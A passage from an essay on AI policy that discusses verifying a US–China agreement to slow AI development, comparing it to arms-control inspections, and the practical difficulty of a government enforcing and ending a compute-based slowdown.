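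An agreement with China would be better if each side could check the other. Amodei compares a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is just about possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the two countries agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. Inspectors could count chips as they can count missiles, but they couldn't easily tell whether a laboratory in Beijing had let its newest model help with research 30 days too soon. An international slowdown would therefore probably have to begin with limits on compute, even if AI-run research is the greater danger.

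### Substitute or use

For a few months, a slowdown can partly substitute for technical capacity. A government that feared an imminent disaster could freeze all training runs above a certain size and use chip counts and electricity bills to check that companies complied. It wouldn't need to know which runs were dangerous. It could also stop every company in the country at once, which even the best-informed developer can't do.

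After that, enforcing the slowdown would take technical expertise. Officials would have to adjust the limit as training became more efficient, watch for dangerous research below it and decide which safety experiments to allow. The hardest part might be deciding when to end the slowdown, if five companies with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips all said they had met the conditions for resuming. Officials who couldn't check those claims would have to accept them or extend the slowdown, with no better basis for choosing than they had when it began.
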